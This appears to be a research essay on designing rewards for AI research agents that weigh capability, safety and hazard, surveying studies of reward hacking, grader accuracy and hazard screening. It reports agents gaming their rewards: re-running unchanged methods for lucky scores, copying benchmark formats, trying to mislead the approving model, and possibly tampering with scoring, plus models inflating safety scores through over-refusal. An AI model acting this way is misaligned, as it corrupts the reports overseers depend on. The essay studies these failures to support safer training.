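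Seen this way, the two explanations describe the same process. The reward for negative answers was a grading flaw and the reward for brevity wasn't, but GRPO uses only the total reward, so a point for a minus sign affects training just as a point for brevity does. The remedies differ, because a better grader would remove the point for the minus sign, while no improvement in token counting would have stopped the models from learning to guess.

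### What carries over to research directions

None of these experiments trained an agent on capability, safety and hazard. Li and colleagues used math and programming tasks, models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, and secondary rewards they invented for the experiments. The programming results were similar. When passing the tests and running quickly were rewarded equally, the 4B model's pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.593 when only correctness was rewarded, because the model wrote fast programs that didn't work.

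The closest test on research proposals used only one reward term. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model with GRPO to suggest improvements to a language-model training program, ran every suggestion, and based the reward on the result. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best suggestion in each batch didn't improve steadily. Versions of two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 suggestions at the start and 119 by the end. More complicated ideas probably became rarer because they more often failed to run and so received zero reward.

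The score was a real experimental result and the only term in the reward. Training still moved the agent towards work that reliably earned some reward, while the researchers cared more about finding one exceptional idea. An agent's choice of research can therefore be distorted towards easy work even when the reward is a single, well-measured term.

Reward terms scored by a judge can also be exploited. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports numerous forms of reward hacking during the training of a model that generates scientific ideas. The developers responded by rewriting the judge's instructions and having several AI agents deliberate over each idea.

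Li and colleagues' theorem applies less directly, because it assumes that no option reliably earns both rewards. The interpretability tool has a safety of 8 and a hazard of 1, so it would earn both rewards in the earlier example, for a total of 6 points. An agent that could reliably propose such tools would have no reason to settle for benchmark refreshes. The risk of exploitation is greatest for work like red-teaming, where pursuing safety means giving up the easy points for low hazard.

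Collapse could also be harder to notice in research than in math. On a problem set where a Llama model rarely succeeded, the version that had collapsed into guessing still had 17.2% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the version trained only on correctness. If proposals that greatly improve safety are rare, a lab might see little change when the agent stops trying to produce them.

A gate needs one primary term that the developers can trust, and it isn't obvious which of the three to choose. Suppose a direction earns its capability score only if its safety score is at least 7. Red-teaming then earns 4, the interpretability tool 2 and the other directions nothing. The gate prevents easier terms from outweighing safety but, like a cap on hazard, it gives the AI much more to gain by fooling the grader. It also doesn't account for hazard, so ruling out red-teaming would require a separate cap.

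Li and colleagues choose the primary term by training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the reward that changes its behavior least. They reason that exploiting a reward usually requires strange new behavior. The method picked correctness every time. But if a model already proposes mostly training recipes, the capability reward might well change its behavior least, and the method would then make safety the secondary term. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward that changes behavior little may still not match what the designers want, and that their method doesn't cover cases with several primary goals.

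Gates are easier to justify when they depend on something a computer can check. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* ranks repeated proposals below every valid one, however large their predicted gain. That rule addresses the kind of narrowing seen in the execution experiment without requiring anyone to judge safety.

### Which term is at risk

Training doesn't necessarily exploit the noisiest term. Random errors in a safety score mostly slow learning. They matter more when someone picks the single best proposal from a large batch, because lucky errors then help determine which proposal is chosen.

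The easiest reward term may dominate when it conflicts with a harder one that the agent rarely satisfies. Low hazard is the most likely to do this, since any trivial project earns it. If 5% of an agent's proposals meet the safety standard, a group of eight contains none of them 66% of the time, and in those groups even a tiny weight on low hazard can have its full effect. A group of 64 would contain none only about 4% of the time. Larger groups would therefore help while the agent still proposes some of the harder work, but not once it has almost stopped.

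A reward term is easy to game when the agent can reliably produce proposals that the grader overrates, and already produces them often enough for training to reinforce them. The damage is worst if these proposals are also worse than average. Any term that a language model scores from the proposal's text could have this weakness, including capability if nobody runs the experiment. Safety and hazard are more exposed because it is harder to get real results that could correct the grader.

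Occasional checks may be enough for the milder cases. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader at every tenth training step, it largely fixed the stalled learning. They needed a perfect grader at every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". No such grader exists for the safety or hazard of a research proposal.

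## How well safety and hazard can be measured in a research proposal

A developer can score the safety of a research direction by having someone judge the proposal, or by doing the research and measuring the result. Anthropic published a study of each approach in August 2026. In the study of proposals, experienced researchers often disagreed, and language models did worse than the researchers. In the other study, experiments gave more trustworthy scores, but only for problems that already have benchmarks. Hazard is harder to measure than safety, because the only full test of a dangerous project is to run it and see whether it does harm.

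### How often safety researchers agree

Baig and colleagues built TASTE, a set of paired proposals, to test whether AI models can judge safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, drawing on real proposals for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each researcher scored alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores.

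Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with each other. Before the discussions, these researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Agreement across all the revised scores was 49%, so the discussions alone didn't help. It reached 68% only for revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, and these were less than a fifth of the total.

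The final test keeps only the 92 pairs where the judgement was confident and the scores differ by at least 2 points. Other researchers agree with the recorded preference on an estimated 77% of these pairs. For 50 of them, Baig and colleagues could compare the preference directly with that of another researcher who had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%. Both figures are for clear cases, but a research agent in training would also produce many unclear ones, where one expert's preference barely predicted another's.

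In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. These were easy to fix. Other disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about a technique or about future AI systems, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A grader who gives one overall score has already traded off several qualities, so the problem of choosing weights comes up again inside the safety term. In TASTE, researchers judge a proposal's overall quality, not how much it would reduce risk, and a narrower question might produce more agreement.

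### Language models as judges

Claude Fable 5, the best of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the recorded preference on 60% of pairs. The worst matched it on 41%, and almost all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so later models may do better.

An accuracy of 60% gives a weak but usable signal for a safety term. A judge that gets 40% of comparisons wrong in each direction has a J of 0.2, by the formula for graders that make mistakes. If the mistakes are random, training still moves the agent in the right direction, with about a fifth of the learning signal a perfect judge would give. A judge as accurate as the researchers, at 77%, would have a J of 0.54.

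But some of the models' mistakes follow a pattern. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favor whichever proposal answered the question more directly, even though they were instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

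Eighteen pairs are a small sample, but this kind of pair matters most for training because GRPO compares proposals written for the same prompt. It would therefore rely on the comparisons that the models got wrong most often. An agent rewarded this way could learn to echo the question instead of proposing more useful work. Hiding the question from the grader is an easy precaution. Showing each pair in both orders is another, because reversing the order changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

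Giving the models examples of researchers' preferences was less reliable. It helped some models, but the models often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A judge trained on a small set of expert ratings could have the same problem.

Other studies report correlations between scores instead of agreement on pairs. If scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of r, two judges prefer the same proposal in a random pair with probability

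agreement = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

The table uses this formula to put results from three studies on roughly the same scale as TASTE. The figures for grant reviewers and panel members come from *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), the comparison of models with reviewers comes from *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), and the last two rows come from *IdeaScientist* (2026).

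| Judges compared | Correlation | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Grant reviewers with one another | 0.24 | 58% |
| Grant panel members with one another | 0.38 | 62% |
| Language models with grant reviewers | 0.22 | 57% |
| Two experts on AI-written proposals | 0.56 | 69% |
| Three best language models with those experts' average | 0.51 to 0.59 | 67% to 70% |

On this evidence, the researchers in TASTE did not disagree with each other unusually often. The models in *IdeaScientist* did much better than those in TASTE, perhaps because its 50 proposals came from nine systems and varied more in quality. The TASTE proposals all came from one system and had already survived several rounds of selection. If agreement falls as proposals become more alike, a grader could become less accurate as training narrows the range of what the agent proposes. The grant data partly contradict that premise,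 because panel members agreed more than reviewers did even though weaker applications had already dropped out. But this may be because panel members use the scale more consistently.

Using several models as judges may not help much. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, models' scores correlated at 0.34 with one another but only 0.22 with the reviewers' scores. The models may share errors that averaging would not remove, although noise in the reviewers' scores could also explain the difference. Judges can also favor proposals from their own model family. *IdeaScientist* chose a Qwen model as its main judge partly because it showed less of this bias than a Claude model. A lab that grades its agent using a model from the same family should check for this bias.

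### Scoring safety by experiment

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* bypasses opinions about proposals. An agent proposes a training method, a computer applies it to a small model for about 30 minutes, and the score depends on how the trained model behaves. For three safety benchmarks on which a method closes shares c₁, c₂ and c₃ of the gap, the geometric mean is:

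score = (c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3)

If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, its score is zero because the results are multiplied. An ordinary average would be 53%. The agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark with large gains on the others. In one search for ways to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the agents could use only a basic training technique. Their best method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark but 1.1% on another, and scored 4.5% overall.

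The geometric mean also makes the score very sensitive to small changes on the weakest benchmark. Raising one benchmark from 1% to 8% of its gap doubles the score, as does raising another from 10% to 80%. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average. If a model starts at 50%, chance alone can easily shift its result by 7% of the gap, so a lucky run can raise the score as much as a real improvement.

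The strongest evidence for the design comes from tests the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an automated audit in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 4.6) invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and grades the responses. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

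Using several benchmarks to measure safety is important because a safety term based on only one could reward methods that do almost nothing for the wider problem. When a team of agents tried to improve results on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a model processes), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so results on the second got worse. Gains from three larger searches, each on a single jailbreak benchmark, also hardly carried over to other benchmarks.

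Pushing the score as high as possible also added little safety in the audits. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points on the leaderboard for each of two failures. The table gives the audit scores, from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Middle of the leaderboard | 5.4 | 2.5 |
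| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked method for deception had a positive benchmark score but made the model worse than no training. Eight audited methods are too few to show whether the benefits level off, and the small models may have had little room left to improve. Still, most of the measured safety gain came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard, and optimising harder makes the score more likely to be inflated by lucky errors.

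### What the safety score left out

A model can look safer just by refusing more requests, so in the jailbreak searches Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless ones. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. In a separate week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, selecting by safety score alone would have favored a method that scored 48.0 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed the refusal check scored 21.6.

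The check on general capability was looser. A drop on one of its three tests counted only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval was entirely below the original model's. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, all ten reported methods lowered the score, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 percentage points. All ten still passed, because with 200 test prompts the check could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way.

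The number of test prompts determined how much instruction-following the agents could trade for honesty, and they had no reason to avoid losses below that threshold. A developer might gladly give up 10 points of instruction-following for a more honest model, but nobody made that choice here. Halving the margin would take about 800 prompts, because the width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

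Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and eight tried to mislead the model that approved proposals (some did more than one of these). Only re-runs succeeded, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. Testing the leading methods again on new examples would remove most of the incentive to re-run methods.

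The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring or overfit the held-out data.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Even an honest score on a safety benchmark can measure capability instead of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on a dozen capability tests, then calculated how these scores correlated with the models' results on each safety benchmark.

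| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 0.78 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A lab could therefore raise its ETHICS score just by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks.

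This kind of overlap makes a reward count capability twice. Suppose a grader bases the safety score on expected gains on TruthfulQA, and gives the training recipe an 8 instead of a 1 because better training reduces factual errors. With weights of 1, the recipe's reward rises from 4 to 11, above the interpretability tool's 9. The formula still appears to weight safety and capability equally.

The correlations are across models from 2024 or earlier, and a research project may affect a benchmark differently from an overall increase in model size. Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, because intuition is unreliable for judging which ones overlap with it.

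Later work has tried to separate safety from capability. In 2025, Ren and others published MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy, and Chen and colleagues used it to score methods for reducing deception. They also compared each trained model with its untrained version, so the agents couldn't gain points by starting from a more capable model. General knowledge was flat or higher for eight of the ten reported methods, and instruction-following fell for all of them. A general rise in capability therefore probably doesn't explain the safety gains.

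### Research without a benchmark

Chen and colleagues measured only things that had a public benchmark or an automated audit. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss research that has neither. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success, and "hard to supervise" if human judgement of it is also systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding how to divide resources between research directions, which is the choice that a safety term is supposed to reward.

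If human judgement is systematically flawed, agreement between experts doesn't prove they are right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. A panel of those physicists would have agreed on many proposals to study it. Similarly, the 77% in TASTE shows that safety researchers share some preferences, but not that the projects they prefer would reduce risk.

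Training on human approval can make this worse, because it removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether because experiments contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on being corrected this way, because developers might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after deploying a dangerous system.

They also warn about evidence that rests on shared assumptions. Ten papers may each suggest that a model is safe, but if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, they can all be wrong. A reward that scores proposals one at a time has the same weakness, because it would give an agent ten good safety scores for ten projects that all fail if one assumption is false.

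Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to judge, but he suggests that automated empirical work could help to test and improve it. Chen and colleagues' results support the first part of this argument. We don't yet know whether success on measurable failures helps with failures that are hard to measure, and an agent rewarded only for the former has no incentive to investigate this.

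Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to test judges without relying on agreement. Researchers could take projects that finished after a model's training data ends, show the model the early documents, and check its judgements against what happened. This would work for safety research with a clear result, but not for projects whose value depends on AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Why hazard is hardest to score

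Past outcomes are a poor guide to hazard. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system. Even much smaller harms are usually too rare to learn from. If one project in 1,000 causes serious harm, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 projects will pass without any. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a lab would need about 3,000 projects without an incident:

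projects needed ≈ 3 / harm rate

That assumes every harm is discovered. People who misuse research have good reason to hide it, and if half of all harms go unnoticed, the number doubles to about 6,000. Harm may also take years to appear, by which time the agent will have gone through many rounds of training. A cap on hazard removes still more evidence, because when the grader wrongly blocks a project, nobody can observe that it would have been harmless.

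The alternative is to check hazard scores against expert judgement, as the developers of SciHazard did for text that an AI had already written. For proposals, simple agreement rates could be very misleading. Suppose two reviewers each flag 2% of proposals as dangerous, entirely at random. They will agree on 96% of proposals, because both will call nearly everything safe. A better measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

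kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random reviewers have a kappa of zero. If they agreed on 98% of proposals instead of 96%, their kappa would be about 0.5. A validation study for a hazard term should therefore report kappa, or at least how often reviewers agree about the proposals that one of them flagged.

Research on a related question suggests how well a language model might screen proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could judge the methodological soundness of 1,099 proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with the results removed. With a standard prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. With a strict prompt to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the unsound proposals but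 only 36.2% of the sound ones.

The strict prompt changed which mistakes the models made but did not make them better judges. Their average J was 0.18 with the standard prompt and 0.16 with the strict one. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, sound or unsound. The reference labels came from reviewers who had seen the full papers, but the models also disagreed with experts who saw only the plans. Those experts judged 327 of the proposals, and the models approved 64.8% of the ones the experts called unsound.

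Soundness isn't hazard, and a model might recognise a plan to make a pathogen more easily than a missing control group. But suppose a hazard gate had the same error rates, and 20 of 1,000 proposals were dangerous:

| Prompt | Dangerous proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Dangerous share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 2.0% |
| Standard | 15 of 20 | 900 of 980 | 1.6% |
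| Strict | 4 of 20 | 355 of 980 | 1.1% |

The strict gate blocks most of the dangerous proposals, but it also blocks nearly two thirds of the safe ones. An agent that can submit more proposals would soon regain the lost approvals and much of the danger. After 2,800 submissions, it would again have about 1,000 approvals, 11 of them dangerous. The protection depends on how many proposals the agent can submit, as it does with a cap and a noisy measure.

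Ho and colleagues also planted flaws in proposals, and developers could test a hazard grader in a similar way. They could add a dangerous step to a harmless plan, describe the step in several ways, including reassuring ones, and count how often the grader notices it. Developers would know the right answer in advance, and nobody would have to carry out the plan. The test can only include dangers its designers have thought of, so a good result would be little evidence that the grader would notice a new danger found by a research agent.
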